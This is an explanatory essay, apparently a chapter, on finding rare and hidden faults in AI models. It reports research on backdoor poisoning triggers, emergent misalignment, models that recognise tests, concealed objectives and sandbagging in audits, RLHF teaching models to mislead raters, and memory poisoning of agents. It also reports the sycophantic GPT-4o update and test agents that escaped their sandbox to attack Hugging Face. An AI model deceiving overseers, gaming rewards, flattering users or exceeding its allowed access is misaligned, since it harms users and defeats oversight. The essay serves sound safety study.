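A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer 999 times and a dangerous one the next time. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a prompt produces a particular bad behaviour its elicitation probability, p. A tester can measure a small p even if a single answer to each prompt would have shown nothing wrong. Their method has five steps:

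1. Collect a sample of prompts, say 1,000, from the same source as the prompts the model will receive in use.
2. Estimate p for each prompt, either by generating many answers or by calculating the probability of one specific answer directly from the model.
3. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
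5. Extend the line to prompts too rare to appear in the sample, such as the worst in 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods, record temperatures and other extremes. It implies that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose that the worst prompt in 100 has p = 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the forecast assumes that it will keep doing so:

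| Worst prompt in | Exponent | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1 million (forecast) | 1.19 | 6.5% |

A tester who generated one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly not have seen the behaviour. Across many prompts, though, the chance that at least one produces it can be high even when the chance for each prompt is low.

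Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against larger sets of prompts. In tests of whether models would reveal dangerous chemical or biological information, they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across a wider range of test sizes, forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. These forecasts were too low in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the ten worst, gave forecasts that were too low in 72% of cases.

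A forecast that is off by a factor of ten would be unacceptable for an aircraft part, but a developer can still use it to tell whether to expect a failure every day or every few years. The larger uncertainty is whether the line stays straight. The experiments covered deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, but going from 1,000 prompts to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million. The line is also based on only ten prompts, so a different sample can give a noticeably different forecast.

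The method also assumes that future prompts will resemble the tested ones, an assumption that proved wrong for CrowdStrike. The tester has to name the bad behaviour in advance. A fault like FFmpeg's, where nothing seen at 30,000 slices indicated what would happen at 65,536, would probably not show up on the line.

Newer methods are meant to measure very small probabilities with less extrapolation. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, and breaks a rare event into a chain of more common steps. If an output requires six steps, each with a one in ten chance once the previous step has happened, its probability is one in a million. A tester can estimate each step's probability from a few hundred samples, whereas seeing the whole chain once would take about a million.

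### Planted triggers

An attacker can give a model a fault that random testing will almost never find. Developers train models on text from the public web, and an attacker who controls some of that text can teach the model a hidden response to a trigger phrase.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on 72 models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). The larger models trained on proportionally more text. With 250 poisoned documents in their training data, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text, although people had assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would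 make large models hard to attack.

If a trigger consists of ten random letters, there are about 140 trillion possible strings. A tester who tried a billion a day would find the right one about once in 390 years, but the attacker, who knows the trigger, can use it at any time.

The trigger that Souly and colleagues tested made models produce gibberish, which is easy to notice and does little damage. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, and many commercial models are much larger. They did not test whether the trigger would survive realistic post-training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a trigger that made a model switch from English to German.

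*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) followed planted triggers through several stages of post-training in models of up to 4 billion parameters. In one set of tests, the largest model still produced the attacker's output in 12.5% of triggered attempts after the last stage (range 1.9% to 22.4%). Without the trigger, the output appeared in at most 0.06% of answers. In the same tests, a different kind of poisoned document had no effect after post-training. The poison made up 0.1% of the training data, a far larger share than in the main experiments by Souly and colleagues, so the result does not show that 250 documents would be enough for a lasting trigger.

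These experiments show that a model can have a fault that ordinary prompts do not reveal, but they provide little evidence about how often such faults arise by accident.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Training that seems to concern only one task can accidentally cause faults in a model's other behavior. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security holes without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models then praised Nazis, gave false answers to factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice, although the training examples contained none of this. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment. A developer who tested only the models' coding would have missed it.

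*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same effect after training on incorrect answers in several fields other than coding, and after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

A leading explanation is that models learn from ordinary text how many kinds of characters talk, including villains. Fine-tuning on harmful examples then strengthens the internal patterns associated with villains, and these patterns affect answers on every subject. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested this by changing the patterns directly. Removing them throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned raised it to as much as 45.4%. These results are stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the patterns both prevented and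 produced the effect.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that emergent misalignment varies from one test question to another. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that fine-tuning models on web documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause it, but fine-tuning them on questions and answers that an AI system wrote from the same material did. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that a small amount of fine-tuning on harmless data can reverse it.

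Dubiński and colleagues found that such a recovery can be incomplete. In one experiment, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes. The fish recipes, 20% of the set, contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard test questions, but when the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

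In another experiment they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations:

| Share of insecure code in the mix | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, same questions in a code-like format |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |

This model would have shown almost no faults on the standard questions, even when nine tenths of its fine-tuning examples were insecure code. CrowdStrike's tests had the same weakness, since every one had a wildcard in field 21.

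The order of training matters too. When Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a model first on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations, it gave misaligned answers to prompts in the code-like format only 0.41% of the time. That is much lower than 22.3%, but a service with a billion prompts a day would still produce many misaligned answers if even a small share of the prompts had that format.

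The researchers describe their experiments as small-scale and artificial. A developer is unlikely to train a model on poisonous recipes on purpose, but a few bad examples can slip into a large training set. The results suggest that developers could check for hidden faults by listing the kinds of data they trained on, rewriting their safety questions to resemble each kind, and comparing the answers with those to the original questions. This would be much harder for an outside tester who does not know the training data.

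### Models that can tell a test from real use

Even a well-chosen test may not show how a model ordinarily behaves, because models can often tell a test from ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model to classify them. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition would give 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest.

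A model's internal activity can contain information about whether a prompt is a test, even when nobody has asked the model. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier that read this activity could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with a score above 0.7.

Some models also say, without being asked, that they might be in a test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found that reasoning about tests and grading also became more common in successive versions of OpenAI's o3 models. These counts are a minimum, because a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

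Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic suppressed the internal signals behind Claude Sonnet 4.5's remarks about being tested, this made misaligned actions more likely in some cases. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that when reasoning models mention being tested, it has little effect on what they do. It also cites an outside evaluator who declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

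Both findings could be right, since they come from different methods. Suppressing an internal signal may also disturb other parts of the model, and counting the model's remarks about being tested misses any recognition it does not express. This uncertainty is a problem for testers because a good result might not carry over to real use.

A model can behave differently in tests without planning to. If it was trained on many exam-style questions, it could have learned to answer them differently from casual ones. Deliberate concealment, in which a misaligned model behaves well in tests to avoid correction, is a separate hypothesis. In either case, the test conditions differ from use, as they did when people danced to a beat to test the Solférino footbridge.

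### Replaying real conversations

One remedy is to test a new model on prompts from real users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took users' conversations with an older model, removed identifying details and the last reply, and had the new model write that reply. An automatic grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they ran the same grader on the new model's real conversations to see whether the earlier counts had predicted its behaviour.

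The replayed conversations looked much more like real use than conventional tests did. When GPT-5.2 classified records of its own behaviour, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. The model's reasoning suggested that it recognised conventional tests by obvious features, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py".

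Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Most of their forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate of misbehaviour. When a misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the replay correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI also tested with deliberately difficult prompts, the replay was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

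The method did less well against the simple guess that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, it beat that guess in 11 of the 20 categories but was no better on average. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Most large errors came from differences between the replay system and the real service, which engineers may be able to fix.

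Replaying old conversations can still miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a million replays. Old conversations also show only what people asked an older model to do. If the new model can do more, its users will probably ask for things that are not in those conversations, just as the Patriot's crews went beyond the use its designers had expected.

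### What AI testers have that bridge engineers lack

Among other advantages over bridge engineers, AI testers can keep a conversation fixed and change only the model. This is nearly the same as putting yesterday's crowd back on a bridge and changing only the dampers, which an engineer cannot do.

Copies of a model's weights are identical, unlike OceanGate's successive hulls, so a finding about one copy applies to every copy. Nobody loses anything if the test copy fails badly. But an attacker who finds a fault in one copy can also expect to find it in the others.

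Trials of AI models are cheap to repeat, whereas no one could afford to build ten copies of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge to see how many would twist. Dubiński and colleagues generated 100 answers to each question and repeated some of the training up to ten times with different random starting points. The repeated training showed that apparently identical training could produce models with very different failure rates.

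Testers with access to the weights can also measure every internal quantity and change it while the model runs. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that the "toxic persona" pattern sometimes predicted misalignment before it showed in a model's answers. OceanGate could have taken a similar warning from the bent lines in its strain data.

An engineer can calculate how long a crack must be to break a part, but nobody has a comparable formula for how strong an internal pattern must be before a model gives dangerous advice. Even a large number of trials covers little of what people can type. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 words, though most are nonsense. Combinatorial testing would help only if testers could list the features of a prompt that might matter, and no one has a complete list.

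### Blind audits

To test how well these advantages work in practice, researchers can plant a fault in a model and ask people who do not know what it is to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the way it was rewarded and to conceal this objective when questioned. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. This shows that an audit can succeed, but it is weak evidence of how often one will, because three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

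Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI system so that they could repeat the audit many times. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as always flattering the user or favouring one country's interests in policy discussions. The AI system questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

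The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits using only ordinary questioning, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group and 22.2% for the hardest, in which the models had learned the behaviour from examples and then received stronger training not to admit it.

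Some behaviours appeared only when triggered. One kind of model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary questioning rarely exposed this. One tool made the models write the user's side of the conversation, and they produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. With this tool, the investigator found the behaviour in 29 of 32 audits of two such models.

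Other audits failed even though the evidence was available. One model's replies became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of test conversations described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery. The audit met the first four conditions of detection and failed at the fifth, as Boeing's review did when it classified a cracked lug as "not a safety issue".

Auditors can also suspect faults that do not exist. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team five models, two of which secretly underperformed on some tests. The team classified only one of the five correctly and suspected all three sound models. When allowed to train the models further, it classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average. Training on a single correct example brought out the full ability of both underperforming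 models, but it sometimes improved sound models too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming.

This study involved only one team and five models, and the people who prepared the models were trying to fool the auditors. Faults that arise by accident may be easier to find, because nobody has hidden them, but they may also be harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that planting a narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly recognisable part of a model, while a fault from ordinary training might be spread more widely. The auditors in their study also knew that every model had something to find, which a real auditor would not know.

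A clean audit should therefore reassure a developer only a little. Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of having a serious hidden behaviour, and auditors never raise a false alarm. If auditors find 58% of such behaviours, a clean result lowers the chance to about 10%. If they find 22%, the chance falls only to 16%.

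## Can faults in AI systems be masked, or build up over time?

An audit can also find nothing because something is masking the fault, as the interlocks did on the Therac-20. In an AI system, the mask could be later training, a line in the model's instructions, a filter, or the software that turns the model's calculations into words.

### Does training on human ratings hide faults?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, argues that this hides problems. Engineers usually make a technology safe by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it, so a method that hides problems is dangerous even if it also fixes some.

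Wentworth compares RLHF to a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. Developers can earn the money by repairing faults or by deleting the code that reports them. The dashboard looks better either way, but in time customers suffer from faults that no longer appear on it. RLHF can hide faults without anyone intending it. If raters regularly overlook a certain kind of mistake, training will favour answers with that mistake over answers with mistakes they notice. Wentworth adds that this can happen even with weak models.

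Suppose a model has 100 faults and raters can recognise 80 of them. If training removes all 80, raters will find nothing in their next test, although 20 faults remain. The model is safer, and those 20 faults were already hidden before training. If training instead removes only 50 of the 80 and changes the other 30 into forms that raters don't recognise, raters will again find nothing, but the model will have 50 hidden faults instead of 20.

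In the discussion under the essay, a critic objected that Wentworth treats iteration as either working or failing. RLHF repairs some faults and hides others, so whether it helps enough depends on how hard the problem is. In the example, even the training that hid 30 faults halved the total. Wentworth answered that companies will fix easily visible problems anyway, because customers complain about them, so safety researchers add little by working on RLHF. He thought their extra work would very rarely decide the outcome. The critic disagreed, partly because finding failures early can lead researchers to better methods.

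*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) continues the argument for the case of an AI system imperfectly trained to accept correction. Its author agrees that improving such a system step by step would probably fail, but doubts that anyone can know this in advance. The author roughly estimates a 75% chance of avoiding a sudden jump in the system's abilities, a 50% chance of avoiding deception and a 30% chance of avoiding confusion about the goal. If the three dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is about 11%. If a project that avoids one tends to avoid the others too, the chance could be as high as 30%.

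A reply to that essay objects that training rewards only what a model outputs, so a model could learn to write convincing reports of searching for its own faults without searching. The essay's author compares this to testing an algebra student. A student who solves harder problems with the teacher out of the room might still be cheating, but each success is some evidence of understanding.

This evidence doesn't show how often ordinary training turns visible faults into hidden ones. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested for this effect by giving people a few minutes to judge each answer. After RLHF, the models were no better at the tasks, but the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for questions about stories and 18.3% for programming problems.

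Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll later examined the original study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). In the story task, the training program had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The separate model that assigned rewards never saw the stories. A model trained this way had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct. When Fluri and colleagues fixed one version of the experiment, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had ended at about 50%.

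They repaired only that version, switched to a newer model and did not repeat the tests with people. They also accept that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in products trained on users' reactions. Their result suggests that hiding faults is rewarded when raters cannot check the answer. Raters with the full story can check it, but they may be unable to check a long proof or a large program.

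The insecure-code models of Dubiński and colleagues are better evidence that post-training can leave in place a fault that standard tests miss. However, the researchers put the fault there deliberately, and they used example conversations instead of human ratings.

### A workaround that hid a compiler fault

In 2025, engineers at Anthropic removed a workaround they thought they no longer needed and exposed a fault they had not known about (Anthropic, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, 2025).

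A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a separate program chooses one. In December 2024, the engineers found that on Google's TPU chips this program occasionally dropped the most probable token, even at a setting where it should always have chosen that token. They added a workaround for that setting.

The engineers later traced the problem to rounding. The model computed its probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, ran some steps in 32 bits. For example, this 16-bit format rounds both 0.4000 and 0.4005 to about 0.4004, but they remain different in 32 bits. Two steps could therefore identify different tokens as the most probable, and the program could drop the top token.

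In late August 2025 the engineers released code that fixed the rounding and removed the workaround. For eight months, the workaround had been masking a separate fault in the fast, approximate method the program used to find the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, this method sometimes returned completely wrong results.

AECL had also removed protection when it built the Therac-25, but Anthropic's engineers had a better reason. They had found and fixed a real cause of the missing token, and did not know that the same workaround also hid a second fault.

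The new fault was hard to diagnose because it could disappear when engineers switched on their debugging tools, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic's tests missed the decline in quality partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, which masked some of the software's errors. Two other faults were degrading answers in the same weeks, so users' complaints formed no clear pattern. One of these faults sent some requests to the wrong servers, at first 0.8% of those for the model Sonnet 4 and 16% in the worst hour. In September the engineers withdrew the new code and switched to an exact method of finding the top tokens.

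The fault was in the serving software, not in the model's weights. The weights had not changed, the faulty step gave correct results on ordinary processors, and the fault did not affect customers who used Claude through other companies' platforms. Anthropic could repair the fault without retraining. The case shows that masking happens in AI services, but it is not evidence that training can mask a fault in a model's weights.

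*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes a similar problem in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic released a change meant to delete a model's older reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A coding mistake made it keep deleting reasoning at every turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. An unrelated display change suppressed the problem in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the version customers used. The mistake had also passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use inside the company. Engineers fixed it on 10 April.

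A commercial product has also masked a habit in a model's weights, although the habit was harmless and the developers knew about it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that its model GPT-5.5 used metaphors about goblins unusually often. The company added an instruction to its programming tool, Codex, telling the model to avoid them. The instruction changed the output but not the weights, so the metaphors can return if someone removes it, and OpenAI published a command for removing it.

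### Do stacked safeguards fail independently?

AI companies often rely on several imperfect protections, hoping that at least one will work. As with the standby pumps, this is much less effective if one cause can defeat several at once.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven ways of making AI systems safe and asked which of seven conditions could defeat each one. Three of the cheapest share almost all their weaknesses: RLHF, a variant in which an AI system gives the ratings, and training a strong model under a weaker supervisor. Each of them could fail under any of these conditions:

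- AI abilities improve very far or very suddenly.
- A model learns early in training to feign good conduct.
- Narrow fine-tuning causes emergent misalignment.
- Good conduct in training does not carry over to new situations.
- Judging an answer is no easier than producing one.

They suggest combining two other methods, debate and representation engineering. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, which might expose a deceptive system but could fail if the two collude. In representation engineering, developers change patterns inside one model, so collusion does not matter, but a deceptive model might defeat these changes. However, they also list poor carry-over to new situations as a weakness of both methods, so both could fail for the same reason.

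Dung and Mai base their comparison on argument and call it exploratory. Two techniques can be weak under the same condition and still fail on different prompts. The comparison also leaves out safeguards that act after training, such as monitors.

Many monitors and graders are themselves language models, and for these there are measurements. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly, and counted how often they gave the same wrong answer:

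| Set of results | Models | Expected by chance | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 13% | 42% |

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same basic design, agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and design. Using a model from a different company as a monitor may therefore help less than expected, particularly if both models are very accurate.

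These figures don't show how often two models go wrong on the same question, which matters just as much. Suppose a model and its grader each answer 80% of four-choice questions correctly, and the grader approves a wrong answer only if it would have given the same one:

| Grader is wrong on | Same wrong answer when both err | Share of the model's mistakes approved |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the questions the model gets wrong | 33% | 7% |
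| 20% of the questions the model gets wrong | 60% | 12% |
| 50% of the questions the model gets wrong | 60% | 30% |

The grader in the last row finds the same questions hard. It still catches 70% of the mistakes, so it is worth having, but the developer's error count will leave out the mistakes it approves. When Kim and colleagues used models as graders, each grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself.

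They also simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants independently, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, about 20% got none.

Voting among models has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made independent errors, the majority would be right on 99.6% of questions. The comparison with the best model slightly understates the value of voting, because someone who needs legal advice may not know in advance which model is best.

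A safeguard that works on a different principle from the model is less likely to share its errors. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend that a model only propose actions and a separate system decide which to allow. A fixed rule that blocks payments above $1,000 works whether or not the model has misread the invoice. But if a person approves the larger payments based only on the model's summary, a mistake in the summary can mislead them.

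### What can build up if weights do not wear?

Answering questions does not change a deployed model's fixed weights, so a fault in them cannot grow with use as a fatigue crack grows in metal. Faults can build up gradually only in something that does change, such as the training data, successive versions of the weights, or the notes kept by an AI agent (a model that uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps).

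| What might build up | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Loss of rare material when models train on model outputs | Shown in experiments |
| A habit that spreads from one model version to the next | Seen in use |
| Traits passed on through unrelated data | Shown in experiments |
| Damage from many rounds of fine-tuning | Single rounds shown in experiments, steady build-up conjectured |
| False entries in an agent's memory | Planted entries shown in experiments, accidental build-up conjectured |

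### Training on model outputs

In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. The models first lost the rare parts of the original data, and eventually their output became poor and repetitive. Researchers call this model collapse.

When models learn from text written by earlier models, rare subjects can disappear by chance alone. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and each model learns from 1,000 sentences written by the previous one. Even if every model copies the frequencies in its data perfectly, there is a 37% chance that the first set of 1,000 sentences will not mention the disease. Once it is missing, no later model can learn about it from this data. The chance that the disease has disappeared rises to 73% after five generations and 84% after ten. Common subjects are much less likely to disappear, so a test made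 up of ordinary questions might show no decline.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that this depends on throwing the original data away. They kept it and added each model's output to the pile, and the models did not collapse. In a simple statistical model, they could calculate the difference. If new data replace the old, the error after n generations is n times the error of the first. If the data accumulate, the error is multiplied by:

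1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations, the error is ten times the original in the first case and 1.55 times in the second. Kasneci and Kasneci likewise say that the severity of collapse depends on whether developers still have fresh, carefully chosen human data.

A habit can spread in a real product without any collapse, as the word "goblin" did in ChatGPT. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI traced most of the increase to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, Nerdy answers therefore mentioned goblins about 80 times as often as other answers.

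In training for the Nerdy personality, the scoring system tended to give higher marks to answers that mentioned such creatures. The habit then grew by almost the same proportion in answers without that personality. Developers also used some models' answers as training examples, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the examples for GPT-5.5. The company removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training.

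OpenAI describes this as a feedback loop, although its figures do not separate the effect of reused answers from that of the reward. A growing tendency to agree with users would be harder to detect than a growing use of the word "goblin", because there would be no single word to search for.

### Traits in unrelated data

Filtering training data works only if people can recognise what they need to remove. Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and trained a second model on the numbers. The second model acquired the trait too. Tendencies to misbehave could pass between models in the same way.

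The effect depended on both models having started from the same or very similar weights. A model with two weights shows why this can matter. Each question is a pair of numbers, and the model's answer is the first weight times the first number plus the second weight times the second number. Suppose training the teacher to have a trait raises its weights by 2 and 1, while the student keeps the starting weights. On an unrelated question with the numbers 1 and 1, the teacher's answer is then 3 higher than the student's. A small training step towards the teacher's answer might raise both of the student's weights by 0.3. The student's answer to a question about owls with the numbers 1 and 0 would then also rise by 0.3, although nobody trained it on owls.

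In a model that started from different weights, the same change might affect some other behaviour. This should reassure companies that train a new model from scratch on an older one's outputs, but not those that make several versions from one starting point. The experiments show that a trait can spread this way when researchers have put it there, but not how often this happens by accident in commercial models.

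### Repeated fine-tuning

Companies often train a model further after its release, to teach it new tasks or correct its conduct. A single round of fine-tuning can change behavior that has little to do with the training material, as emergent misalignment shows. But further training can also reduce a fault, as when training on clean text gradually weakened one of the triggers that Souly and colleagues had planted.

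*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) describes a test of whether post-training has removed a behaviour or only hidden it. The researchers train a model to misbehave, suppress the behaviour with standard methods, and then train the model again, either on the data that first caused the behaviour or on 6,000 examples of ordinary reasoning. They measure the behaviour at several points along the way. The original data could teach the model the behaviour again, so if the behaviour returned after training on ordinary reasoning, that would be better evidence that it had only been hidden.

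Faults that build up steadily over many rounds of fine-tuning would be easy to miss. Suppose that a model gives a bad answer to 1% of prompts, and each round makes bad answers 10% more common. A test of 10,000 prompts would find about 100 bad answers before the first round and 110 after it. Chance alone often produces a difference that large, so a developer who compares each version only with the previous one could approve every round. After 20 rounds, the test would find about 670. Also comparing each version with the original would reveal the trend after a few rounds. Real models may not drift this regularly, but keeping the original for comparison takes little effort.

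### Stored memory in long-running agents

Some agents store notes from one session and read them in the next. An error can grow while such an agent runs and disappear when someone restarts it with an empty memory, so it is more like the error in the Patriot's clock than a crack.

Suppose an agent that pays a company's bills guesses that a supplier allows 60 days for payment, and saves the guess as a note. A month later it reads the note and treats it as a fact. Kasneci and Kasneci describe such memories as "silently authoritative". If each session has a 1% chance of adding a false note and nobody removes any, the chance of at least one after 200 sessions is 87%. The agent may also base new notes on the false one, and deleting the original would not correct them.

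Kasneci and Kasneci cite experiments in which attackers changed an agent's later behaviour by planting false entries in its memory, sometimes through ordinary conversation. They add that these experiments do not show how common the problem is in deployed systems. Their paper offers no measurements of its own, and the idea that an agent's innocent mistakes accumulate in the same way is still a conjecture.

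Tests that start with an empty memory cannot find this kind of fault. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend testing whole sequences of sessions. Developers could also run the same task on two copies of an agent, one with six months of notes and one with none, and investigate any difference. Wiping the memory regularly would limit the damage, but it would also delete useful notes. A less drastic precaution is to store each note with its source, so that the agent, or a person checking its work, can tell a supplier's written terms from a guess.

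## Have AI developers missed warnings from their own systems?

Recording where an agent's note came from helps only if someone later reads the record. AI developers log what their models do, test each version before release and run alarms on their networks. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had signs of trouble that their staff did not look at or did not act on.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o

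On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version of the model was sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked useful when tested alone. One was a training reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which could favor sycophancy because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

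Before the release, the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to launch measured it. The company released the update despite the testers' concerns.

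The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked, because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn better ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one update in ten is badly sycophantic, and that users like 90% of updates whether they are sycophantic or not. A good trial result then leaves the chance of sycophancy at 10%. If expert testers feel uneasy about 80% of sycophantic updates and 20% of the others, their unease raises the chance to 31%, so their vague complaint is stronger evidence than the trial. The complaint's actual strength as evidence depends on how often the testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well.

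By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the user trial looked good.

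### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, so it ran them without the safeguards it uses in the versions for customers. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with each other.

Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

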